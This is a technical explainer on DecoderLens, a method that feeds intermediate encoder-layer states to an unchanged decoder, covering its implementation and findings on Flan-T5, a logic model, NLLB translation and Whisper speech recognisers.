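# DecoderLens: reading the encoder layers of encoder-decoder transformers through the model's own decoder

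## How the method works and how to run it

DecoderLens is a method for looking inside encoder-decoder transformers, neural networks in which an encoder turns an input into vectors and a decoder turns those vectors into text. It takes the vectors from an intermediate encoder layer and passes them to the unchanged decoder, which produces text as usual. Repeating this at every layer gives a series of texts, which a researcher reads for signs of how much of the task the encoder has completed by each layer. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues introduced the method in *DecoderLens* (October 2023) and tried it on the question-answering model Flan-T5, a small network for propositional logic, the translation model NLLB and the speech recogniser Whisper. The conference version, *DecoderLens* (2024), was published in June 2024 in the Findings volume of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Most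 chatbots have no separate encoder, but encoder-decoder models remain common in speech recognition, as Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues note in *Beyond Transcription* (2025).

### Encoder, decoder and cross-attention

An encoder takes in the whole input at once, such as a sentence split into tokens (words or pieces of words) or a recording split into short frames. It holds one vector, called the hidden state, for each position, and every layer updates all of these vectors. In each layer, self-attention first mixes information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network works on each position separately. Each of these two steps computes a change and adds it to the existing vector, so the hidden state after layer 10 is the hidden state after layer 9 plus two additions. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and it is why neighbouring layers tend to hold similar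 vectors. *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes how sound in Whisper passes through two convolutional layers and then through the main encoder layers, of which the smallest model has 4 and the largest has 32.

The decoder produces the output one token at a time. Its layers have the same two steps, with a third, cross-attention, in between. In cross-attention, the decoder computes a query vector from its current state, and a key vector and a value vector from each of the encoder's vectors. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score for that input position. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the weighted sum of the values is added to the decoder's residual stream. In translation, most of the weight can fall on the source word that matters for the next output word. All decoder layers use the same vectors from the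 top of the encoder, and the input affects the output only through them. The encoder's last step, the final normalisation, rescales these vectors, and this small step matters a good deal to DecoderLens.

### The logit lens, and why it stops at the decoder

DecoderLens adapts the logit lens, a technique for reading decoder-only models such as GPT-2 that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published in 2020. These models end by multiplying their last hidden state by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The logit lens multiplies the hidden states of earlier layers by the same matrix to get a provisional next-token prediction at each layer. This works because of the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output. If each layer adds only a little, the hidden states approach their final form gradually, and a matrix that fits the last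 one will often fit earlier ones reasonably well.

The logit lens often gives readable predictions, but not always. A network whose layers also rotated the vectors could compute exactly the same outputs while the lens returned gibberish. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the language models BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

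There is no reason to expect the technique to work on an encoder. The output matrix comes at the end of the decoder, and no residual stream connects the encoder to it. The decoder uses the encoder's vectors only to compute keys and values, so training never pushes them towards a form that the output matrix could turn into sensible scores. Encoder and decoder vectors can also differ in size. In the logic model that Langedijk and colleagues trained, an encoder state has 128 numbers and a decoder state has 64, so the multiplication is undefined. Positions don't match either. The fifth vector in Whisper's encoder corresponds to a short slice of audio, which need not contain the fifth word of the transcript.

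### The definition

Since the output matrix alone cannot read an encoder, DecoderLens uses the entire decoder. Langedijk and colleagues write the normal output of a model and the output of the lens as

$$\text{normal output} = \mathrm{Dec}(f(\mathrm{Enc}(w)_n))$$

$$\mathrm{DecoderLens}(w, i) = \mathrm{Dec}(f(\mathrm{Enc}(w)_i))$$

Here $w$ is the input sequence and $n$ is the number of encoder layers. $\mathrm{Enc}(w)_i$ is the hidden states after layer $i$, with one vector for each input position. The function $f$ is whatever the model does to the encoder's states before the decoder receives them, in practice the final normalisation. $\mathrm{Dec}$ is the decoder together with the procedure that picks its tokens. The second line differs from the first only in one index, and the model's weights are unchanged. Early exit means stopping at an intermediate layer and treating its states as final.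 DecoderLens exits early only from the encoder, since the decoder still runs all its layers.

DecoderLens produces a whole answer, translation or transcript, while the logit lens ranks single tokens. This lets a user see intermediate stages of a sentence, such as the right words in the wrong order. DecoderLens also needs no training, unlike a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that a researcher fits to hidden states to test for a chosen property. Langedijk and colleagues suggest that a full decoder may handle somewhat unusual vectors better than a single matrix does, but they do not test this.

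DecoderLens takes more computing time than the logit lens because it runs a complete round of text generation for each layer, where the logit lens needs one matrix multiplication. It also gives one text for the whole input, so it cannot show which position held which information. The decoder is working on vectors unlike those it had in training, so if an early layer holds the right information in a different form (representational drift), the text may not show it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, sort interpretability methods into those that observe a network as it is and those that alter it to study causes. DecoderLens falls somewhat awkwardly between the two. It changes no weights, and its users mostly just read the output, but it sends the decoder vectors that the intact model never would.

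### Running it

For a single input the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the encoder once and save the hidden states of every layer, including layer 0, the embeddings that enter the first layer.
2. Take the states of layer $i$ and apply $f$ to them.
3. Give the result to the decoder and let it generate a full output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other layers.
5. Sort the outputs into categories, and score them against the correct answer.

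The encoder needs only one pass because the states of layer 12 are the same whether or not layers 13 to 24 run afterwards. The Whisper module of SpeechBrain, an open-source speech library, can return the states of all the encoder's layers from one call. Decoding is the slow part because a 24-layer encoder needs 25 decodings per input, counting the embeddings. Langedijk and colleagues asked Flan-T5 for the capitals of 193 countries in two spellings, capitalised and lowercase, which required 9,650 decodings for one model.

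Langedijk and colleagues ran their pre-trained models in Hugging Face's transformers library. The library's source file for the T5 family, *modeling t5*, shows how to do the swap without rewriting the model. If a call supplies its own `encoder_outputs`, the program skips the encoder and sends the supplied vectors to the decoder. The call should still include the attention mask, which marks the padding added to shorter inputs in a batch. Without it, the decoder treats padding as part of the sentence. The encoder's code applies the final normalisation, $f$, so the user has to apply it to vectors supplied this way.

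### What the final normalisation does

T5 uses a simple variant of layer normalisation called root-mean-square normalisation. It divides each vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. For example, if the learned weights are all 1, the vector (3, 4) has a mean square of 12.5, whose root is about 3.54, so it becomes roughly (0.85, 1.13). The vector (30, 40) becomes the same thing, because its root mean square is also ten times larger, about 35.4. The method removes this difference in scale but keeps differences in direction, so (4, 3) becomes (1.13, 0.85). Ordinary layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned offset, but it handles scale in the same way.

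The decoder needs $f$ because no later step corrects the scale of the encoder's vectors. In the T5 code, cross-attention normalises the decoder's own states before computing queries, but it uses the encoder's vectors as they arrive. If two input positions have scores of 1 and 2, the softmax gives them weights of 27% and 73%. If the encoder's vectors were ten times longer, the scores would be 10 and 20, and the second position would get more than 99.99% of the weight. The values would also be ten times larger. Residual stream vectors can differ considerably in length between layers, so without $f$ a user might easily mistake an effect of scale for missing information.

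Later work supports this. Glazer and colleagues applied a method of the same form, which they call Encoder Lens, to the 32-layer Whisper large-v3. They call the step crucial because without it the decoder struggled to produce coherent or grammatical text. *Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) studied image generators, where a text encoder guides a model that draws pictures, and likewise found that skipping the step produced meaningless images. Neither group quantifies the damage, but seeing the same failure in two such different kinds of output is fairly persuasive.

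### Two checks on the implementation

At $i = n$ the two formulas are the same, so the lens at the last layer must reproduce the model's normal output token for token under the same decoding settings. This is the basic test of any implementation and is worth running before looking at intermediate layers. Common causes of failure are a missing attention mask and a model left in training mode, where dropout randomly alters the vectors.

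Another reason is how the library saves its states. In the T5 file, the loop over the layers stores the hidden states before each layer runs. After the loop, the program applies the final normalisation and then stores the last entry. A 24-layer encoder therefore returns 25 sets of states. Sets 0 to 23 are raw, and set 24 is already normalised, so a script that applies $f$ to all 25 normalises the last one twice.

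A second pass would be harmless if the learned weights were all 1, but real weights differ from 1, and the second pass applies them again. With weights of 2 and 0.5, for example, one pass turns (3, 4) into about (1.70, 0.57), a ratio of 3 to 1. A second pass gives about (2.68, 0.22), a ratio of 12 to 1. Because the vector now points in a different direction, the decoder may produce worse text at the top layer than the model normally would. Someone who missed the error could conclude that the last layer spoils a correct answer from the layer before it.

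The opposite mistake, never applying $f$, is harder to notice. The script still passes the basic test because the library has already normalised the one entry that the test uses, but every intermediate layer reaches the decoder raw. A second check is therefore needed, and it uses a hook. PyTorch, the framework underneath the library, lets users attach this small function to a component, and it runs whenever that component finishes. A hook on the last encoder layer captures its raw output, and applying $f$ to this by hand should give the same numbers as the encoder's final result. If it does, the same code is safe to use on layers 0 to 23.

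This is the storage order in the T5 file. Whisper and NLLB have their own source files, which anyone using those models should check unless they rely on the hook. Module names don't reliably identify the $f$ in the definition. In T5, $f$ is the encoder's `final_layer_norm`, but every layer of Whisper's encoder also contains a `final_layer_norm`, which is an ordinary intermediate step.

### Decoding, layers and categories

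The definition doesn't specify how the decoder picks its tokens. Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring token at each step, while beam search keeps several partial outputs and returns the one with the best total score. Langedijk and colleagues mention beam search as an example but do not state which setting they used, which makes their results harder to reproduce exactly. The choice could matter most at early layers, where the decoder has little information to use. Depending on how it corrects for length, beam search can favour very short outputs, which may change the number of empty ones. Greedy decoding is the simpler default. Random sampling is best avoided because differences between draws would mix with differences between layers. For Whisper, Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* directs users to the library's `generate()` function, whose settings should be the same at every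 layer.

Some studies read only a subset of the layers. Toker and colleagues read every fourth layer, which is enough to show a broad trend but can miss a change that comes and goes within three layers. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (2025) tried only layers 24 to 32, aiming to improve recognition of languages with little training data. It chose the best layer using a development set, which is data kept separate from the final test. Using the same recordings to choose and test the layer would make the best of the nine look good partly by luck.

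Langedijk and colleagues then sorted the outputs for the capitals questions into seven categories: the correct answer, another city, the name of the country, a repetition of the question, a tautology ("the capital of X is the capital of X"), an empty output, and everything else. They chose these categories after reading the outputs. That is sensible for a first look, since nobody can know beforehand what a decoder will produce from an intermediate encoder layer, but a later user with a definite hypothesis would do better to choose the categories using one part of the data and count the outputs in another. An accuracy score alone would treat a wrong city and an empty string as the same error, though they suggest quite different things about a layer.

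Longer outputs need a graded measure in addition to the categories. In speech recognition this is usually the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. This rate can be misleading at early layers, because decoders there often repeat a phrase until they reach the maximum length. If the correct transcript has ten words and the decoder produces forty, at least thirty words are extra and the error rate is at least 300%. With a limit of twenty words, the same loop could score as low as 100%. An average over early layers can therefore reflect the length limit as much as the encoder, so a study that reports such an average should also report the limit.

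## What the method shows in question answering, logic and translation models

### Country capitals in Flan-T5

Langedijk and colleagues began with three sizes of Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions (Google Research, *Models*). The three models have 780 million, 3.0 billion and 11.3 billion parameters. All have 24 encoder layers, but the larger models have wider hidden states, with 1,024 numbers per position in the smallest model, 2,048 in xl and 4,096 in xxl, according to configuration files on Hugging Face. In the limitations section of the conference version, Langedijk and colleagues write that every model they evaluated had fewer than 700 million parameters, which cannot be right because even the smallest Flan-T5 they used is larger.

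The prompt was "What is the capital of X?" for each of the 193 members of the United Nations, once with normal capital letters and once in lowercase. For Colombia, the xl model produced these outputs:

| Encoder layer | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | What |
| 3 and 8 | What is the capital of Colombia? |
| 12 | The capital of Colombia is Bogotá. |
| 16 | Colombians are a very friendly people. |
| 19 | Buenos Aires |
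| 21 | colombia |
| 24 | bogota |

The right answer appeared halfway through the encoder, disappeared for several layers and returned at the end. Results across the whole list of countries were similar. With capitalised prompts, all three models gave more correct answers from some intermediate layer than from the last one, but with lowercase prompts the last layer was always the best. The smallest model repeated the question through a long run of layers. The xxl model did this less and, with capitalised prompts, reached correct answers at much earlier layers.

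The scoring could affect the comparison between layers, because Langedijk and colleagues required "a full string match" and do not say how they treated accents or letter case. A strict comparison with "Bogotá" would mark the last layer's "bogota" as wrong. If the last layer often drops capital letters that the middle layers keep, strict scoring alone could put a middle layer ahead. Letter case affects the names of all capital cities and accents affect about a dozen, so anyone repeating the experiment should remove both differences before scoring.

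The DecoderLens paper takes the contrast between lowercase and capitalised country names as a sign that the model stores geographical knowledge in different places depending on capitalisation. It speculates that tokenisation is the cause. Flan-T5 splits 188 of the 193 lowercase names into several tokens, but only 87 of the capitalised ones, and the encoder might need extra layers to combine the pieces of a name before it can find the capital city.

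This is plausible, but they did not test it, though their data would allow it. Among the capitalised prompts, 87 names take several tokens and 106 take one. If putting a name together takes extra layers, correct answers should appear later for the 87 multi-token names. Even if so, this would explain only the late answers to lowercase prompts. It would not explain why accuracy on capitalised prompts falls again before the last layer.

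The word "stored" is also risky. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) studied mT5-xl, a multilingual relative of T5 that also has 24 encoder layers. They added noise to the tokens that name the subject of a fact, which lowered the score of the right answer, then restored the original activity a few layers at a time to see where the score recovered. Restoring the feed-forward activity at the subject's last token raised the score throughout the encoder, so no narrow band of layers stood out as the place where the fact is stored. The answer itself emerged mainly through cross-attention in the later decoder layers.

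This does not refute the claim about Flan-T5, because their prompts were statements with a gap to fill and mT5 has had no instruction training. But it suggests that layer 12 in the Colombia example may hold only "Colombia" and "capital", in a form the decoder can use to retrieve Bogotá.

### Picking the best layer after the fact

The result for capitalised prompts also has a statistical weakness. Langedijk and colleagues measured every layer, picked the best one and compared it with the last, all on the same 193 questions. The highest of many noisy scores is usually a bit too high. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $N$ questions, the standard error is

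$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With an accuracy of 70% on 193 questions, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points. If all 24 layers were truly 70% accurate and their errors were independent, the best layer would on average score about 6.4 points too high and appear to beat the last layer by that much through luck alone.

Real layers are not independent, because neighbouring layers mostly get the same questions right. The early layers that repeat the question never score well enough to be selected. With five independent candidates, picking the best would add just under 4 points on average. Selection alone could therefore explain a lead of three or four points, but it is very unlikely to produce a lead of fifteen.

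The 193 countries are the complete list, so the best layer did score higher on these exact prompts. The uncertainty is about whether it would also do better on other questions, such as ones about currencies or rivers.

Finding the same result in three models adds only limited support, because the best of 24 layers will nearly always match or beat the last one. The lowercase prompts are better evidence because the last layer performed best on them in all three models, even though any other layer could have beaten it by luck. I therefore trust the contrast between the two spellings more than the size of any middle layer's lead.

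An easy remedy is to choose the layer on half of the countries and score it on the other half. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* separated the two steps in this way, and its result for Asturian shows why this is worth doing. Layer 29 did best on the development data, but on the test recordings its word error rate was 59.6%, slightly worse than the last layer's 58.7%.

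### A logic model with a known chance level

Propositional logic allows tighter control than questions about capital cities, where it is hard to tell what a wrong answer reveals about a layer. Langedijk and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to read a formula with at most five variables, *a* to *e*, and write truth values that make it true. For "not *a*, and *b* or *c*", a correct output is "a 0 b 1", where 0 means false and 1 means true. The output can leave out *c* because its value makes no difference once *b* is true.

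The encoder and decoder have six layers each. The training set contained 800,000 random formulas of up to 35 symbols, and a solver program supplied one correct answer for each. The results are pooled from three copies of the model, each trained from a different random starting point. The models solved 93% of unseen formulas.

Each of the five variables can appear with a 1, appear with a 0, or be absent, which gives $3^5 = 243$ combinations, or 242 possible outputs without the empty one. On average, 29% of these satisfy a given formula, so a random guess should score about 29%. The embeddings and the first two encoder layers score below that.

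Even so, nearly all the wrong outputs had the correct format. This is not evidence about the encoder, because the decoder still wrote variables and values in the right order when the authors fed it random noise. They report no such test for Flan-T5 or NLLB, where the fluency of a sentence from an early layer may also come from the decoder alone. They also don't report how often the outputs from noise were correct. That figure would be a better baseline than 29%, since a decoder given only noise may produce some assignments more often than others.

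The 29% is an average, and results also vary widely between formulas. Besides random formulas, the authors used about 30,000 that they built from four templates. In the table below, XOR means that exactly one of two parts is true. The last column shows how many of the 242 outputs make the example true, regardless of the values assigned to variables outside it.

| Template | Example | Outputs that solve it |
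|---|---|---|
| Simple conjunction | *a* and not *b* and *c* and *d* | 3 (1.2%) |
| Local XOR | (*a* XOR *b*) and (*c* XOR *d*) | 12 (5.0%) |
| Non-local XOR | (*a* XOR *b*) and (*b* XOR *c*) | 18 (7.4%) |
| Non-local clauses | (*a* or not *b*) and (*b* or not *c*) and (*c* or not *a*) | 18 (7.4%) |

Layer 3 can already solve simple conjunctions. Since guessing would solve roughly one in eighty of them, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison with 29% suggests. The same layer fails on formulas with XOR, and it fails in a regular way. For "not *d* XOR not *a*", layer 3 gives "a 0 b 0 d 0" and layer 4 gives "a 0 d 1". The truth table shows which is right:

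| *a* | *d* | not *a* | not *d* | Exactly one true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no (layer 3) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes (layer 4) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

Layer 3 also assigns a value to *b*, which does not occur in the formula. Its values for *a* and *d* follow a simple rule that gives 0 to a variable that appears with "not" and 1 to a variable that appears without it. Langedijk and colleagues call this a local solution because it treats each variable separately. The rule makes both "not *a*" and "not *d*" true, which would satisfy a conjunction, but an XOR is false when both its parts are true.

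At layer 3, the output was a local solution for at least one subformula in 87% of cases and for both in 53%. For the local XOR template, random well-formed outputs would reach only about 21% and 1%. Other layers produced local solutions much less often. Layer 3's answers to these formulas are wrong but far from random, which an accuracy score alone would not show.

The authors conclude that the encoder first processes information about each variable separately, and combines information across variables only in later layers. The results also fit a more modest reading, in which layer 3 records which variables occur and which have a "not", and the decoder turns each record into a 0 or a 1. A further check would be to separate XOR from its opposite, IFF, which is true when both parts have the same value. Local solutions should satisfy a simple IFF, since they make both parts true. The authors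 group the two operators together when they sort the short random formulas, which could hide this difference.

Layer 4 brings the largest improvement on everything except simple conjunctions, but it still makes errors when one XOR or IFF is nested inside another, or when two parts of a formula share a variable. For example, "*b* XOR (*b* and *a*)" is true only when *b* is true and *a* is false. Layer 4 incorrectly gives "a 1 b 1", and layer 5 gives the correct answer, "a 0 b 1".

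Layers 5 and 6 also shorten answers that were already correct. In about 20% of cases, their output is the previous layer's output with an average of 1.3 variables removed. For "not *b*, and *c* or *a*", layer 4 gives "a 1 b 0 c 1" and layer 5 drops the unnecessary *c*. Layer 6 then gives "b 0 c 1", which is also correct but no shorter than layer 5's answer. Layer 2 also solves this formula, but 19% of all possible outputs do, so a single early success means little.

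For random formulas, layer 6 replaces a correct answer from layer 5 with a wrong one in 2.6% of cases. Langedijk and colleagues suggest that this could be "overthinking", a term from earlier work on language models whose later layers do the same. Only a fifth of these failures come from removing a variable that the answer needed. The handmade formulas could not show the effect because the researchers had removed every formula that the complete model failed to solve.

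### Translation in NLLB

For translation, the evidence comes from quality scores and from reading examples, because the outputs aren't limited to a list of 242. Langedijk and colleagues used NLLB-600M, a model with 12 encoder layers that covers more than 200 languages. They tested it on 1,012 sentences from Flores-101, a collection of sentences with professional translations. The tests covered translation in both directions between English and three languages with plenty of training data (French, Italian and Dutch), and between English and two with little (Xhosa and Zulu).

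They scored translation quality with BLEU and COMET. BLEU counts how many words and short word sequences in the output also occur in a human translation, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings from the source, the output and a reference translation. They also measured repetition by comparing how often the most common token occurs in the output and in the reference.

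The last measure concerns word order. A parser turns each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations, and the tree edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn the source's tree into the translation's. The measure is the model translation's distance minus the human translation's. If the model's translation is 8 changes away from the source and the human translation is 12 away, the result is −4, which means the model's translation is closer to the source's structure than the human one.

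Quality rises steeply around the middle of the encoder, except in translation into Xhosa and Zulu. One example of this rise is the French translation of the English sentence "In late 2017, Siminoff appeared on shopping television channel QVC."

At layer 1, the output is a fluent French sentence about taking a break in a conversation, and only the word for television connects it to the source. The year appears at layer 3. At layer 4, the output is about a television channel that "a été mis en vente" (was put up for sale), which captures the idea of shopping but in the wrong sense. From layer 5 onwards, the output has Siminoff appearing on the channel QVC. "Shopping" appears at layer 7, and "late" is translated only at layer 11, as part of "Fin 2017".

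A similar mistake appears in the translation of a French sentence about a funeral in Rome. At layers 4 and 5, "enterrement" (burial) is translated as "entertainment", which resembles it only in spelling. At layer 6, the translation is correctly "funeral". The number of mourners in the translation also rises, from 4 at layer 1 to 4 000 at layer 2 and the correct 4 000 000 at layer 6.

Details can disappear from the output after they first appear. In a sentence about a professor called Ehud Ur, the French output includes his name at layer 7, omits it at layer 8 and includes it again at layer 9. Layer 9 receives only what layer 8 passes on, so layer 8 must have held the name in some form, even though the decoder did not write it.

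When the decoder is given outputs from the first half of the encoder, it repeats words far more than the human translations do. The DecoderLens paper infers that early layers mostly model which words tend to occur together. I find this inference weaker than the rest, because a decoder may also repeat itself or produce stock phrases when it has little usable input. For example, one Dutch sentence begins with the equivalent of "According to scientists", but the English output from layers 1 and 2 begins "According to the Bible". This looks more like a stock phrase from the decoder than a result of how the early layers process Dutch.

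The outputs stay closer to the source's word order than human translations do, and Langedijk and colleagues count this as further evidence that intermediate layers work locally. But they also report that word order settles early, so much of the closeness may be a general feature of the model's translations. They measured this only for languages with plenty of data and at layers with a BLEU score above 10, which leaves out the poorest outputs.

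Translation from Xhosa and Zulu into English improves sharply halfway through the encoder, as it does for the other languages, but translation into Xhosa and Zulu does not. Langedijk and colleagues link this to *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando and Gállego, 2022), which they cite as evidence that the model makes little use of the source text in such directions. They suspect that the decoder handles unfamiliar vectors poorly when generating these languages. The October 2023 version of their paper referred to "poor encoder capabilities" here, which the conference version changed to "poor intermediate outputs".

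NLLB's design supports the later wording. The encoder receives a tag for the source language only, and the decoder receives the tag for the target language. For a given English sentence, each encoder layer therefore produces the same vectors whether the model is translating into French or Zulu, so the difference between target languages must arise in the decoder or in the scoring. BLEU may add to the difference, because Zulu and Xhosa express in one long word what English expresses in several, and a wrong ending makes the whole word count as wrong.

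In their conclusion, Langedijk and colleagues list translation with little training data among the harder tasks that only the final encoder layers address. That cannot explain the results for translation out of English. A DecoderLens comparison of how an encoder handles different languages should vary the source language and keep the target language fixed.

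## What the method shows in speech models

Four research groups have decoded from intermediate encoder layers of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and their results differ widely. In a 24-layer Whisper model, the transcript is nearly right from about two thirds of the way up the encoder, but in the 32-layer large-v3, most of the text is unusable until the last two layers.

### Removing layers from a 24-layer Whisper

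Rees, Hughes and Reid ran the earliest of these experiments at a hackathon in November 2022, eleven months before DecoderLens. *Interpreting Catastrophic Failure Modes in OpenAI's Whisper* examines why Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase that nobody said. They removed layers from a model with 24 encoder and 24 decoder layers. If you remove the top *k* encoder layers but keep the final normalisation, the decoder reads layer 24 − *k*, exactly as in DecoderLens.

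The project's code page, *Whisper Interpretability*, published by jplhughes, reports results by the number of layers removed. Removing up to 8 encoder layers caused little loss, quality declined gradually after 10, and repetition and "junk" appeared after 15. Counting layers from the bottom, the output was good down to layer 16, got worse from layer 13 down and became incoherent from layer 8 down. By contrast, removing more than 3 decoder layers made the output unreadable.

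These boundaries are rough because the description gives no error rates or number of recordings. According to the same description, the upper encoder layers mostly helped with words late in the transcript, which is relevant to the later studies.

### From empty output to transcript

Langedijk and colleagues tested three sizes of Whisper: base (6 encoder layers), small (12) and medium (24). They took 100 recordings in each of nine languages from CoVoST 2, a collection that pairs short spoken sentences with transcripts and translations. In one English recording, the speaker says "turning off gadgets that are not in use can save a lot of energy". Whisper-medium produced these outputs:

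| Encoder layer | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | (empty) |
| 8 | of the world |
| 9 and 11 | tornado |
| 10 | i am going to talk about the new technology… |
| 13 | i am going to go ahead and turn it over to you… |
| 14 | tony i am glad you are here |
| 15 to 19 | turning off gadgets that are not news… |
| 20 | turning off gadgets that are not used… |
| 21 to 24 | (correct) |

The layer 15 result agrees well with the hackathon result, where layer 16 was still good. The remaining mistake is phonetic, since "not news" and "not in use" sound almost identical when spoken quickly.

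The words at layers 8 to 11, which Langedijk and colleagues call irrelevant, include "tornado", which begins much like "turning". So do "turn it over" and "tony", which appear a few layers later. The resemblance could be chance in a single example, but outputs from large-v3 show the same pattern more clearly.

Much of this progress doesn't show up in the word error rate. An empty output scores 100% because all 14 words are missing, and "tornado" also scores 100%. The full output of layer 13 has 23 words, none of them correct, so it scores 164%. Layers 15 and 20 both score 14%, though "not used" preserves the meaning and "not news" does not. It therefore helps to read some of the outputs when plotting error rates by layer.

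The same sequence of empty output, unrelated words, long repetitive text and then a transcript appeared for most recordings in all nine languages. It also held for the other two model sizes, except that the early layers of Whisper-small produced single unrelated words where base and medium produced nothing. Langedijk and colleagues interpret empty output as a sign that the information is "not yet ready for transcribing", but the exception suggests that a decoder's own tendencies also affect whether it produces nothing or a stray word.

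### Transcription before translation

Whisper can also translate speech into English. In all three model sizes, the error rate fell at earlier layers for transcription than for translation, and Langedijk and colleagues conclude that the encoder represents the information needed for transcription in earlier layers.

As with the target language in NLLB, only the decoder receives the instruction to transcribe or translate, so both tasks use the same encoder vectors. By the middle layers, the decoder can already get the words of the original language from these vectors, but it needs something from later layers to produce English. Word error rate exaggerates the gap somewhat because it counts a good translation in different words as wrong. This raises the translation curve at every layer, so comparing where the curves start to fall is fairer than comparing their heights.

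A different kind of experiment supports the view that what translation needs appears in the encoder's late layers. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* used the encoder's vectors to search for the spoken translation of a sentence among recordings in another language. The researchers removed sentences containing names or loanwords, which sound alike across languages and could give the answer away. With the 67 to 108 sentences left for each language pair, the search still worked far better than chance in the final layers of Whisper-large-v2. They also compared two smaller models of similar design, and the one that had learned to translate did better than the one that had not, especially in its final layers.

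### Encoder Lens and Whisper-large-v3

Glazer and colleagues published the same procedure under the name Encoder Lens in August 2025, crediting Diffusion Lens as their inspiration. Neither their original paper nor the March 2026 version in the AAAI proceedings cites DecoderLens, so a search for earlier results should include both "DecoderLens" and "Encoder Lens".

Researchers decoded 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese from every layer of Whisper-large-v3. Layers 0 to 22 gave mostly empty text or stray punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, the decoder sometimes wrote a grammatical sentence that began like the recording and then departed from it. One recording starts "Yes, I need repose", and layer 26 gave "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." The decoder began repeating itself in loops at layer 27, and the loops were worst at layer 30. About 60% of the recordings showed this repetition.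 Only layers 31 and 32 gave fluent, correct transcripts.

In a Chinese example from the paper's appendix, the recording begins *zai jia shang* ("in addition") and later contains *yi er xian* ("first- and second-tier"). Layer 24 gave *zai jianada* ("in Canada"). At layers 25 and 26, the output began almost correctly, reached *yi er*, which also means "one two", and continued with the numbers up to eight. Layer 29 kept repeating *zai jia li* ("at home"). The decoder seems to have picked up fragments of sound and filled in the rest with likely words, as it may have done with "tornado".

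The fragments don't always come from the beginning of a recording. For a 27-word English recording, the decoder's output from layers 26 and 27 was "I'd like to see what this looks like", which is close to a phrase from the middle. That phrase was gone at layers 28 and 29. The output from layer 30 repeated the opening words, "They worry me", dozens of times, and the output from layer 31 was the whole passage. Since one more layer was enough to produce a transcript, the vectors at layer 30 were probably close to a form that the decoder could use.

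### Qwen2-Audio

Glazer and colleagues ran the same 400 recordings through Qwen2-Audio, an Alibaba model that transcribes audio and answers questions about it. It joins a speech encoder to a large language model, which acts as the decoder. The encoder's vectors come before the text, and the language model processes them as it would earlier words, without cross-attention.

They report that the last five layers reliably gave accurate transcripts, compared with two in Whisper-large-v3. In the Spanish example in their appendix, however, only layers 31 and 32 were correct. Layer 28 gave "toda la day i'm sad and lonely for the most part", and layer 29 gave faulty Spanish that broke off early. Layer 30 was close, but it replaced the mention of shrouds covered in blood with "suffering".

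Qwen2-Audio's encoder probably differs from Whisper's, so a difference in readability between the two models could come from the encoder itself as well as from what happens after it. Glazer and colleagues describe Qwen2-Audio's encoder as "frozen", which would mean that Alibaba left Whisper's weights unchanged. But Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, used Whisper-large-v3's weights as a starting point and list the encoder's parameters as trainable. For the previous model, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen-Audio*, froze the language model during the main training stage and trained only the encoder. Whisper and Qwen2-Audio are both public, so a direct comparison of their weights would show whether the encoder changed.

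Qwen2-Audio's early layers often produced the sentence "Kids are talking by the door", whatever the language of the recording, whereas Whisper's produced no text. Glazer and colleagues suspect that Qwen2-Audio memorised the sentence from RAVDESS, a collection of acted emotional speech. In the Spanish example, the sentence appears at 15 of the 33 layers, counting layer 0.

They found the sentence at least once in 390 of the 400 files. In their breakdown by language, 263 of the 390 are for Chinese, and another stock phrase appears 89 times for English and 95 times for Spanish. If these are all counts of files, the sample must have contained at least 447 files, not 400. The sentence is clearly common, but its exact share is uncertain.

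### Early exit as a way to improve transcripts

Early exit can also have a practical use. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, which credits DecoderLens, tested whether stopping Whisper-large-v2 early improves transcripts in seven languages that the paper describes as unseen in training. The researchers suspected that the last layers tie the vectors too closely to the languages Whisper was trained on.

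The table gives word error rates and character error rates, which count errors by letter instead of by word. The number in brackets is the layer chosen on the development data. The best layer sometimes differed between the two measures, so the results in one row do not always describe the same transcripts.

| Language | Word errors, last layer | Word errors, chosen layer | Character errors, last layer | Character errors, chosen layer |
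|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyz | 194.3% | 106.6% (24) | 138.2% | 100.5% (24) |
| Irish | 121.8% | 101.3% (24) | 85.5% | 79.2% (31) |
| Sorani Kurdish | 122.4% | 102.6% (25) | 57.2% | 57.2% (32) |
| Kabuverdianu | 92.6% | 91.6% (29) | 35.1% | 34.4% (29) |
| Javanese | 90.8% | 87.3% (29) | 41.3% | 36.1% (29) |
| Cebuano | 54.4% | 52.9% (29) | 19.2% | 17.6% (29) |
| Asturian | 58.7% | 59.6% (29) | 16.4% | 16.4% (32) |

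The largest gains, for Kyrgyz, Irish and Sorani Kurdish, are the least useful, because even the improved transcripts have word error rates above 100%, which is what an empty transcript would score. Wrong and missing words can add up to at most 100%, so the last layer's 194.3% for Kyrgyz includes at least 94 extra words for every 100 spoken. The whole improvement could come from writing fewer extra words.

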